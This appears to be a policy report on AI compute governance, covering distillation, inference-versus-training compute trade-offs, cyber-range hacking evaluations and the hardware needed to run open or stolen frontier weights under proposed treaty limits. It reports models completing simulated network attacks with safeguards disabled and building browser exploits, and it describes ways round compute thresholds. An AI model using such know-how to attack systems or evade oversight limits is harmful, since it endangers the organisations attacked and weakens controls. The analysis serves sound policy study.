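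DeepSeek's cleaner test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model released before the first reasoning model, so its training data could not have contained a reasoning model's worked solutions. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. It learned to reason without a teacher, but a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 55.5%. The distilled model started from a newer Qwen model, which may explain some of the difference.

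In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that distillation lets Chinese developers speed up or skip some phases of their work but can't give them a whole model. She thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they are so close behind American companies, and considered several other factors, including genuine innovation and trade secret theft, at least as important. But she also said that public information does not show how large a role distillation plays.

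Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. This is weak evidence that distillation contributes little, because DeepSeek could have used other models as teachers. OpenAI's complaint was about DeepSeek in particular, so DeepSeek may have obtained more of its data from sources other than Claude. Sokhansanj wants the US government's AI testing centre to study how much distillation contributes before Congress adopts stronger measures.

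Measuring distillation's effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores don't isolate this effect either, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which may be the easiest skills to copy but are also the ones a company with limited resources would prioritize.

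Epoch AI's estimate gives the best sense of how much distillation can help. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined. If distillation makes a company's compute go four times as far, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to two and a half. Epoch AI finds distillation more convincing than the other explanations it considered, because leading companies can also adopt their rivals' published ideas, whereas a stronger model's outputs mainly help companies that are behind. So the official could be right about what narrowed the gap, even if most of what Chinese models can do comes from their developers' own pretraining and reinforcement learning.

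Distillation's contribution may also be shrinking. Lambert finds that it mattered more when fine-tuning on examples accounted for most of the improvement after pretraining. Reinforcement learning now accounts for a larger share. Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came too late to help train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, though it could help train their successors. Distillation may be more useful when a company enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and needs its first good examples.

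### What does not transfer

Distillation transfers broad knowledge poorly, because a teacher's answers cover only the questions it was asked and a small student has less room to store facts. OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than the full versions on tests that require a lot of recall. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. A student may also do well on familiar benchmarks but less well on other tasks, as models trained to imitate ChatGPT did.

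A developer also cannot copy the practice that a model gets from reinforcement learning. Most of the compute in this stage goes to generating the model's own attempts, and a teacher's attempts cannot replace them. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning run that started from V3, about 70 times what the student in the example above would need. A company that wants to match the best models therefore still needs chips, practice tasks and reliable ways to mark the model's work.

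A distilled model can surpass its teacher, however. According to Lambert, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it well. In April, a White House memorandum stated that models distilled without permission do not replicate the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

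Frontier Model Forum warns that a student model may acquire strong coding skills while learning little, if any, of the teacher's safety training. A collection of thousands of solutions to programming problems will contain few refusals. A teacher with strong safeguards should refuse to write instructions for a weapon, so distillation is better suited to copying general skills that have dangerous uses, such as finding flaws in software. Sokhansanj says distillation's effect on both dangerous capabilities and safeguards still needs testing. A small group may not have to distil a model itself, because DeepSeek published the weights of its student models.

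## Whether inference compute can replace training compute

Someone who can't get a better model can use more compute to run the one they have. How much this helps depends on the task, the method and, very often, whether there is a reliable way to recognise a right answer.

### Ways to spend more compute on a task

The simplest method is to let a reasoning model write more before it answers, so that later steps can build on or correct earlier ones. Very long tasks involve more text than a model can process at once. To work within this limit, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, had the model replace earlier parts of its work with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens.

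*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, a model makes many separate attempts at the same task, and the user then needs a way to choose among them. If the task is to write code, a program can run each attempt. Otherwise, a second model can grade the answers, or the user can take the most common one.

In search, the model proposes several next steps, judges which look promising and continues from those. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue judged over 100 million positions a second using brute force and hand-written rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo examined far fewer, because one trained network suggested good moves and another estimated who would win. Most tasks given to language models have no equivalent of a winning position, so search is often limited by how well the model judges its own unfinished work.

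Several agents can also share a task. While one maps a computer network, another can write a program to break into part of it. This saves time only if the task divides into parts that can be done at the same time.

### Many attempts and a checker

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

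Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 2%, coverage is 64% with 50 attempts and 98% with 200. At p = 0.001%, coverage is 0.2% with 200 attempts, and reaching 95% would take about 300,000. If the model lacks something essential to the solution, p is zero and more attempts don't raise coverage.

An average success rate can hide the fact that a model has no chance of solving some problems. Suppose a model has a 4% chance per attempt on each of half the problems in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average is 2%, but its coverage can never exceed 50%, however many attempts it gets.

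Coverage also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. At p = 2%, 200 attempts produce about four right answers and 196 wrong ones. Taking the most common answer works only if the right one is more common than any particular wrong one. If a checker instead accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about four right answers and ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 29% of the time. More attempts don't improve this, because the right and wrong answers increase in proportion, so the user needs a better checker.

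McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gain from perfect feedback on their answers. They let six models submit answers repeatedly, and either told the model whether each answer was right or told it only that they had saved the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, resubmitting added 25 points to the score with feedback and 9 without. Even the 9 points overstate the gain, because they counted a question as solved if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, models tended to reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one.

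The same researchers compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. Splitting the budget raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath (expert mathematics) and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), it added only about 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with a split budget. Some problems take a long time to solve, and repeated attempts don't help if each one runs out of tokens halfway through.

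### An exchange rate, and an error in it

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that a developer could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute usually save about two orders of training compute, after which performance levels off. In mathematics and coding, it reports that five to six orders save three to four.

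Some of the evidence came from generating many answers and keeping the best. In one coding test, generating a thousand times as many samples improved results as much as using over a hundred times more training compute. The rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute varies a lot, plausibly because extra inference compute helps when a task lets the model do something useful with it, such as search, revise or check its work. McFadyen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Snell and colleagues in support of this explanation.

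In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla updated the calculation of how much inference compute can replace training compute, using public benchmark results for recent models and Epoch AI's figures for their training compute, many of which are estimates. He grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens each model had generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens over a full run of the benchmark, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

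The difference is a factor of 14.4 (1.6 million divided by 111,300), or 1.16 orders of magnitude, rather than the 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25) that Ruiloba Portilla reports. His figure therefore makes inference look like a less efficient substitute for training than his data imply. Ord's rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude of inference compute replaces 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, is also slightly low for this case, where the figure was about 0.86.

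Tokens are not compute, either, because a smaller model needs less arithmetic for each one. Under the standard recipe for efficient training, a developer with ten times the compute makes the model √10 (about 3.2) times larger and uses 3.2 times as much data. Ord makes the same assumption when comparing the costs of training and inference. If it holds here, the model with less training needs

14.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 4.5

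times as much inference compute to get the same score, after a training run a tenth of the size.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often someone uses the model. Suppose both developers followed the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. The larger model would have 289 billion parameters and the smaller one 91 billion. One run through the benchmark would take

larger model: 2 × (2.89 × 10^11) × (1.113 × 10^5) ≈ 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP

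smaller model: 2 × (9.1 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^6) ≈ 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The smaller model uses 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP more each time, but its developer saved 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training. The extra inference uses up this saving only after

(9 × 10^24) ÷ (2.3 × 10^17) ≈ 40 million runs

An actor with a few thousand tasks would stay far below that number, so it would benefit greatly from replacing training compute with inference compute. A company with hundreds of millions of customers might pass that number quickly. Ord calculates that once inference accounts for most of a model's lifetime compute, using ten times more inference per task raises the total nearly tenfold, whereas ten times more pretraining raises it only about threefold. Such a company therefore has good reason to keep paying for large training runs.

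The result depends on the assumed model sizes. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, but the larger model has only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). If the two models in the example differed this little in size, the one with less training would need ten times the inference compute instead of 4.5 times, and the saving would last for about 15 million runs, which is still far more than a small group would need.

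### Where the trade stops

This exchange rate covers only one order of magnitude of training compute and may not hold beyond that range. On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference tokens on the vertical axis, a line can join all the combinations that give the same score. Villalobos and Atkinson expected this line to be L-shaped. Around the bend, more of one resource makes up for less of the other. Further up, the line is vertical because the model has had too little training to reach that score, and extra tokens no longer help. Ruiloba Portilla traced rough L shapes in the recent data, though many parts of the graph had few results.

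He also found that scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period he examined. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. He therefore doubts Ord's example of a 10^24 FLOP model that performs like a 10^27 FLOP one. But the plateau has moved to larger token budgets over time, and his analysis leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, which gave the largest savings in the earlier estimates for mathematics and coding.

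The two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them together. The larger one scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much from extra tokens as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it to catch up. The estimates of these gains each use only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

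Ruiloba Portilla draws conflicting conclusions about hard tasks. He writes that larger models gain more from each extra token on harder and longer tasks, and the gpt-oss results roughly support this. But he also writes that inference replaces training most effectively on those same tasks. If small models gain little from extra tokens on hard tasks, inference must be a poor replacement for training there, however much it helps models that have already been trained with more compute.

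The data are also observational. The best runs at 100,000 tokens and at a million may come from different models, because nobody tested a single model at steadily larger token budgets. Models with more training compute also tend to differ from the others in age, data and methods. The 14-fold figure therefore compares groups of models and doesn't measure how much any particular model would gain.

McFadyen and colleagues did raise the budgets of individual models. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the largest budget evaluators typically use.

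| Benchmark | Largest typical budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests look tiny mainly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. According to AISI, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench is more convincing evidence of a plateau, since using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain was about one and a half problems. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled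 off early, while newer ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

### Larger budgets in hacking tests

Researchers' best evidence on how inference compute affects dangerous skills comes from hacking. Hacking is well suited to extra inference compute because an agent can usually tell at once whether an exploit worked.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran with unusually large token budgets. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount, up to the limit of 50 million. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. That is cheap for an attacker, but each further gain of the same size costs twice as much as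 the last.

AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Someone could instead use the 50 million tokens for 25 short runs. If the model had a 5% chance on every task, the coverage formula gives a 72% chance that at least one short run succeeds, so short runs would be the better choice. But the 5% may consist of a few easy tasks that the model nearly always solves. In that case, the short runs would solve the same tasks repeatedly, and only longer runs would solve any others.

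AISI also expresses performance as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models of mid-2026, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one other recent model. With 20 times the tokens, the weaker model therefore had a longer horizon than the best models had on the small budget. When both had the large budget, the best models' horizon was about 3.5 times as long as the weaker model's, compared with about 3 times on the small budget.

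This supports both sides of the argument over chip control, because an attacker can use extra inference to reach a fixed level of hacking ability, but not to overtake an opponent who has a newer model and as many tokens.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes an independent study with similar results. Lyptus Research found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers allowed 10 million tokens instead of 2 million.

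Tests with small token budgets can greatly underestimate a model's ability because long tasks take so many tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. The amount varies a good deal between tasks, and AISI has tested the relationship only in hacking and software engineering. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it keeps the 2.5-million-token limit partly because, without it, the newest models succeed too often to calculate a time horizon.

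AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test models on longer attacks. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, with 100 million tokens each, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished it in six of ten.

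In McFadyen and colleagues' results, the performance of Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Claude model, levelled off well before 100 million tokens. They think it had reached the limit of its ability. On the graph with the L-shaped lines, it would be on the vertical part.

Zero Energy is a harder range, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and $429. Sol might have succeeded with a larger budget, but the gap in success rates suggests that better training mattered more here than extra tokens.

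The range was easier than a well-run company's network in some ways. Nobody was watching for intruders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a wrongly configured router let the models reach internal systems sooner than the designers intended. Still, the attack took very little compute. If GPT-6.2 Astra had 400 billion active parameters, a typical run would use about

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (7.31 × 10^7) ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP

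That is less than a millionth of the 10^26 FLOP yardstick. Limits on large clusters would not stop someone who already had the weights from carrying out a single attack of this kind, although running a model this large requires substantial hardware.

These results probably overstate what inference could add to a biological attack. AISI finds that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, and expects it to help less when feedback is absent, slow or unreliable. Someone planning to grow a pathogen can have a model write a thousand protocols, but a computer can't test which of them work. HealthBench's flat results fit this pattern, although it doesn't test weapons knowledge.

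### Turning inference into training data

All the methods so far have to pay for the extra inference again on every new task. Iterated distillation and amplification, AlphaGo Zero's training method, is meant to pay for it once. Each new model (M₁, M₂ and so on) learns to give directly the better answers that the previous one reached with extra inference:

M₀ → amplified M₀ → M₁ → amplified M₁ → M₂

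Progress continues only while extra inference still improves the answers and training still carries some of that improvement into the next model.

AlphaGo Zero met both conditions for a long time. According to Ord, it took 36 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to none. Its full run had about 1,160 rounds. It stopped improving when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own search.

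Even then, most of its superhuman strength came from inference. Removing the search lowered the final system's rating by 2,130 points. Under the usual rating formula, the system without search would win only about one game in 200,000 against the full version. Someone who stole the network but lacked the compute to run the search would have a player of only professional standard. If language models behaved the same way, repeated distillation would put a good deal of ability into the weights but leave a large advantage for whoever had more chips.

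Most of the compute in such a loop goes into generating answers. Suppose a developer has a model with 37 billion active parameters make 100 attempts at each of a million problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, and keeps one correct solution to each. One round takes

generating: 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^12 ≈ 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP

training: 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^10 ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP

Generating the answers takes about 33 times as much compute as training on them, and the developer could spread it over many separate sites. Ten rounds would take about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the yardstick. The example assumes that the model produces a correct solution to every problem. The developer would also need a checker, because without one they would train the next model on mistakes, and each later round could add more.

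Developers already do something close to a single round. DeepSeek, for example, kept only its model's correct attempts for further training. Nobody has publicly shown that a language model can keep improving over hundreds of such rounds, as AlphaGo Zero did. Ord lists several ways this could fail: the gains could level off early, each round could take too long, or every new model might need more parameters to absorb the previous model's results.

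The indirect evidence is hard to interpret. Ruiloba Portilla reports that the price of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give factors between 27 and 32,000. He also finds that models have become smaller relative to their training compute, at a rate that halves their size about every 15 months. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data, but they would also appear if companies only wanted to serve their customers cheaply. Shrinking also has limits. He cites research in which models below a certain size failed to learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data.

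Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a sudden jump, followed by improvement two to three times as fast as among models that don't reason at length. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of this. But developers increased inference compute and reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the trend doesn't show how much of the speedup came from training models on their own best work.

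The three measures that sped up all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. If the loop works for language models, it will probably work first on problems that a computer can mark. These include many hacking tasks, so repeated rounds could train into the weights some of the skill that attackers now have to use extra tokens to get.

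## What hardware it takes to run open or stolen frontier weights

For a small group, the main constraint on running a model is usually memory rather than arithmetic. A machine has to hold all the weights in fast memory and read many of them again for every token, so its memory capacity and bandwidth determine which models it can run and how quickly.

### Memory and speed

The memory a model needs is

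memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB at eight bits (one byte) per parameter and 500 GB at four. The working memory stores intermediate results for the model's context, the text it is currently using, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess that text for every new token. Longer texts and more simultaneous conversations require more working memory.

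To generate a token, the machine reads each active parameter once, which limits how fast it can answer a single user:

top speed = memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a machine can read from memory each second, limits how fast it can generate text. For a model with 32 billion active parameters stored at four bits each, the machine reads 16 GB per token. With a bandwidth of 800 GB a second, it can generate at most 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than people read.

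According to Moonshot AI's official description of the model, *Kimi K3*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the file at 1,561 GB in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). At exactly four bits per parameter it would be 1,400 GB, but the format also stores scaling factors, and some parts of the model use more bits. The active parameters therefore take up about 58 GB, which the machine must read for each token. A machine that reads memory at 800 GB a second can generate at most 14 tokens a second.

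### Quantisation, experts and batching

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four cuts the memory needed to hold the weights, and the time needed to read them, to a quarter, but rounding the weights can make the model less accurate. Moonshot reduced this loss by training K3 with four-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards. The four-bit file is therefore the standard version, and compressing it further risks making the model worse.

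K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of its weights. Most of the weights belong to 896 small networks called experts, and each token uses only 16 of them, plus some parts that every token shares. This cuts the weights read and the arithmetic done per token to about a twenty-seventh of what using every weight would require. It saves no memory, because the next token may use any of the other experts.

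Batching means processing tokens for many users together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. It works less well with experts, because different tokens need different ones. If n tokens choose their experts independently and evenly, the share of experts that at least one of them uses is

1 − (1 − 16/896)^n

For 64 tokens processed together, the machine reads 68% of the experts. That is 38 times as much expert data as for one token, so the reading per token falls by only 40%. For 1,000 tokens, it reads practically every expert, which is 56 times as much data as for one token, and the reading per token falls to about an eighteenth. A company with thousands of users can therefore run K3 much more cheaply per token than somebody running it alone.

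### The largest open models on real machines

Moonshot released the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, and it is the same size, so K3's hardware figures apply to it. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone with a machine that can run it therefore has an agent close to the best closed models on at least some tasks.

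The cheapest machines with enough memory are probably desktop computers. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's announcement of a workstation with up to 512 GB of memory that the processor and graphics chip share. The base version has 96 GB and costs $5,499, and an upgrade to 256 GB costs another $4,000. At the upgrade's price per gigabyte, the 512 GB version would cost about $16,000. It could just hold the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 at four bits per parameter, but it would have almost no working memory left unless the owner compressed the model further.

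Four of these workstations could hold K3. Apple representatives said a cluster of four can run from a single wall socket, so its power use would not reveal it the way a large training cluster's does.

The next step up is a server with eight data-centre GPUs. *Kimi K2.6*, a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, recommends eight Nvidia H200s for a later version of K2, or other GPUs with about 640 GB of memory in total. For K3, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight Nvidia B300s, which have about 2,300 GB of memory in total, or eight AMD MI355Xs.

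Yotta Labs (2026), which sells cloud computing, argues that K3 can't realistically run on one eight-GPU server, but its calculation assumes 192 GB of memory per GPU, and a B300 has 288 GB. Yotta Labs also reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving the model to customers.

The table combines these memory figures with published prices. MIRI's *Summary*, which describes a proposed AI treaty, put the cost of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025, and the other H100 purchase prices scale that figure up or down. Most of the rental prices come from *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft. It lists eight B200s at $74 an hour. The B200 is the model before the B300, so eight B300s probably rent for at least that much.

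| Hardware | Memory | Approximate price | Holds Kimi K2 at 4 bits? | Holds Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Mac Studio | 512 GB | $16,000 (estimate) | Barely | No |
| Four Mac Studios | 2,048 GB | $64,000 (estimate) | Yes | Yes |
| Eight A100s | 640 GB | $20 an hour | Yes | No |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | $250,000, or $36 an hour | Yes | No |
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | $500,000 | Yes | No |
| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | $74 an hour or more (estimate) | Yes | Yes |
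| 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | $1 million, or $64 an hour | Yes | Yes |

The last rental price is low because Hyperstack charges less for spare capacity that it can take back at any time. Hyperstack ran K3 on those 32 H100s although vLLM's guidance did not list them as suitable. K3 generated only 5.8 tokens a second for one user and 14 a second in total for four users. Each of these H100s reads about 2,000 GB a second from memory, so by the formula for top speed, all 32 together could generate roughly 1,100 tokens a second.

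The test reached about half a percent of the upper limit set by memory bandwidth, probably because the GPUs had to exchange results many times per token over the ordinary Ethernet connecting the four servers. Four linked Mac Studios would have the same problem to some extent.

Hyperstack's logs also show working memory for only about 140,000 tokens across all conversations, although the company says the model kept its full context of a million tokens. At 5.8 tokens a second, a reply of 10,000 tokens takes 29 minutes and costs about $31. Someone with a few important questions might accept that, but an agent that needs tens of millions of tokens would take months.

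### Older chips and Chinese chips

Serving a model doesn't require the newest hardware. Eight A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, can run the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 at six bits per parameter. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the price of such a server at $150,000 to $200,000. Its figure for running the same model at eight bits on eight H100s looks wrong, because the weights alone would take 685 GB and the GPUs have only 640 GB.

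Older chips lose some speed. The H100 can't do arithmetic directly on four-bit numbers, so it has to convert K3's weights to 16 bits during each calculation. The conversion takes time but hardly any extra memory.

Chinese chips can also run the largest open models. SGLang is another program for running models, and its guide *Kimi K3* includes a set-up with 32 Huawei Ascend A3 cards, the same number as for H100s. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei announced support for the newer model on the A3 and the Ascend 950. Moonshot had already tested K3 on chips from several manufacturers, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

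This is good evidence that the model runs on Huawei's chips, but not that it runs well. SGLang had finished checking only two of its K3 set-ups, both on B300s. Tool use, which agents depend on, did not yet work on Huawei's chips. Export controls on the best Nvidia chips can make serving slower and more expensive in China, but they can't prevent it.

### The delay before frontier performance reaches a gaming PC

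Epoch AI estimates that the best gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500, can run models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. Stored at four bits per parameter, EXAONE's weights take up 16 GB, half of the card's memory.

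Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, and it warns that the real delay may be somewhat longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Agents that work for a long time also need a lot of working memory, and the card has only 32 GB in total.

AI Engineer (2026) reports a less optimistic forecast by Ahmad Osman, who expects that in late 2027 a single card of this kind will run a small model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models. Osman calls this forecast conservative. Nobody expects GLM-5.2 itself to fit on the card.

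If Epoch AI's estimate still holds and developers keep releasing good small models, chip controls can't keep a given level of performance from the owner of a gaming PC for much more than a year after that level first appears. Someone who can spend $64,000 on workstations can get it sooner.

### What a limit of 16 H100s would catch

MIRI, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that would limit training runs and require owners to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI says that is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

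In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second limit, which would require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. The aim was to stop someone from secretly training a model on thousands of small, unregistered clusters linked over the internet. MIRI calculates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of doing this and require five times as many clusters.

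The new limit also affects who can run models. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. Sixteen H200s can run K3, and the original definition wouldn't have required their owner to register them. Their combined memory of about 2,260 GB puts them well over the new limit.

However, 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 GB of memory, and the rule applies only above that. They could hold a trillion-parameter model at eight bits per parameter, with 280 GB left for working memory. They could also hold K3 if it were compressed to three bits per parameter, or about 1,050 GB, with some loss of accuracy. So the limit still allows private use of very large models that are already public. To prevent private use of a trillion-parameter model at four bits, the limit would have to be below about 500 GB, which is less memory than a single Mac Studio has.

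It is unclear whether the treaty would cover four linked Mac Studios. Their combined memory is well above 1,280 GB, but inspectors would have to decide whether a desktop processor counts as an AI chip. MIRI's formal definition refers to "accelerator memory", but its explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which these computers don't use. The wording matters mainly for running frontier models, because desktop computers are poorly suited to training them.

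### One copy or thousands

One copy of the weights in memory can serve many requests at once. According to SGLang, a server with eight B300s can handle 60 to 101 simultaneous requests to K3, depending on the settings. Someone who can afford one such server can therefore run something like a team of agents.

That hardware is more than enough for some kinds of harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working exploits for six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out each attack from published fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A would-be poisoner would probably use much less compute. These actors can also wait the roughly 20 hours that four Mac Studios, running K3 at 14 tokens a second, would take to produce a million tokens.

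Other kinds of harm depend on volume. A government that wants to read a whole population's private messages, or attack thousands of organisations at once, needs a great many agents working in parallel. So does a company that wants to automate AI research.

Suppose a state wants to run 10,000 agents on K3, and each server with eight B300s can handle 100 of them. It needs 100 servers, or 800 GPUs. At the B200 rental price of $9.25 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $65 million a year. The cluster would be far above MIRI's limit, so the treaty would cover it. But a government that watched only for clusters as large as those used in frontier training, such as the 43,000 H100s in the earlier example, could easily miss it. A million agents would need 80,000 GPUs, which would be much harder to hide in one place, though the state could divide them among many sites.

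Large operators also get far more from each chip. In a test with 64 GPUs, SGLang reached about 3,000 tokens a second per GPU. At $9.25 per GPU-hour, a million tokens would cost about $0.86, while a single user of Hyperstack's 32 H100s would pay about $3,100. This compares a nearly ideal set-up with a very poor one, and the slow network accounts for much of the difference. Still, big companies' low prices are a bad guide to the cost of running a large model privately.

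*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is about 460 million a second, which would take roughly 150,000 GPUs at SGLang's rate. Fireworks probably needs far fewer, because the total likely includes text that the models read, which takes less time than generating new text, and because many of the models are smaller than K3. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, but only if they run on cheap models.

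A limit set in FLOP per second also loosens over time. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On these figures, the same amount of rated compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A regulator worried about mass deployment would have to lower the limit regularly or use a measure closer to how much work the chips can do.

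### Stolen weights

Stealing a closed model would give an actor the same options as downloading an open one, but with a more capable model. A stolen model about as large as K3 would need similar hardware, though the leading American companies don't disclose their models' sizes. A thief would also need software that can run the model's architecture, which projects such as vLLM and SGLang supply for open models on the day of release.

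In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, described five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The first level should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets. The third should stop organised criminal groups and insiders, and the fourth should stop routine operations by the most capable states. The fifth should stop those states' highest-priority operations, but RAND judged that level out of reach at the time.

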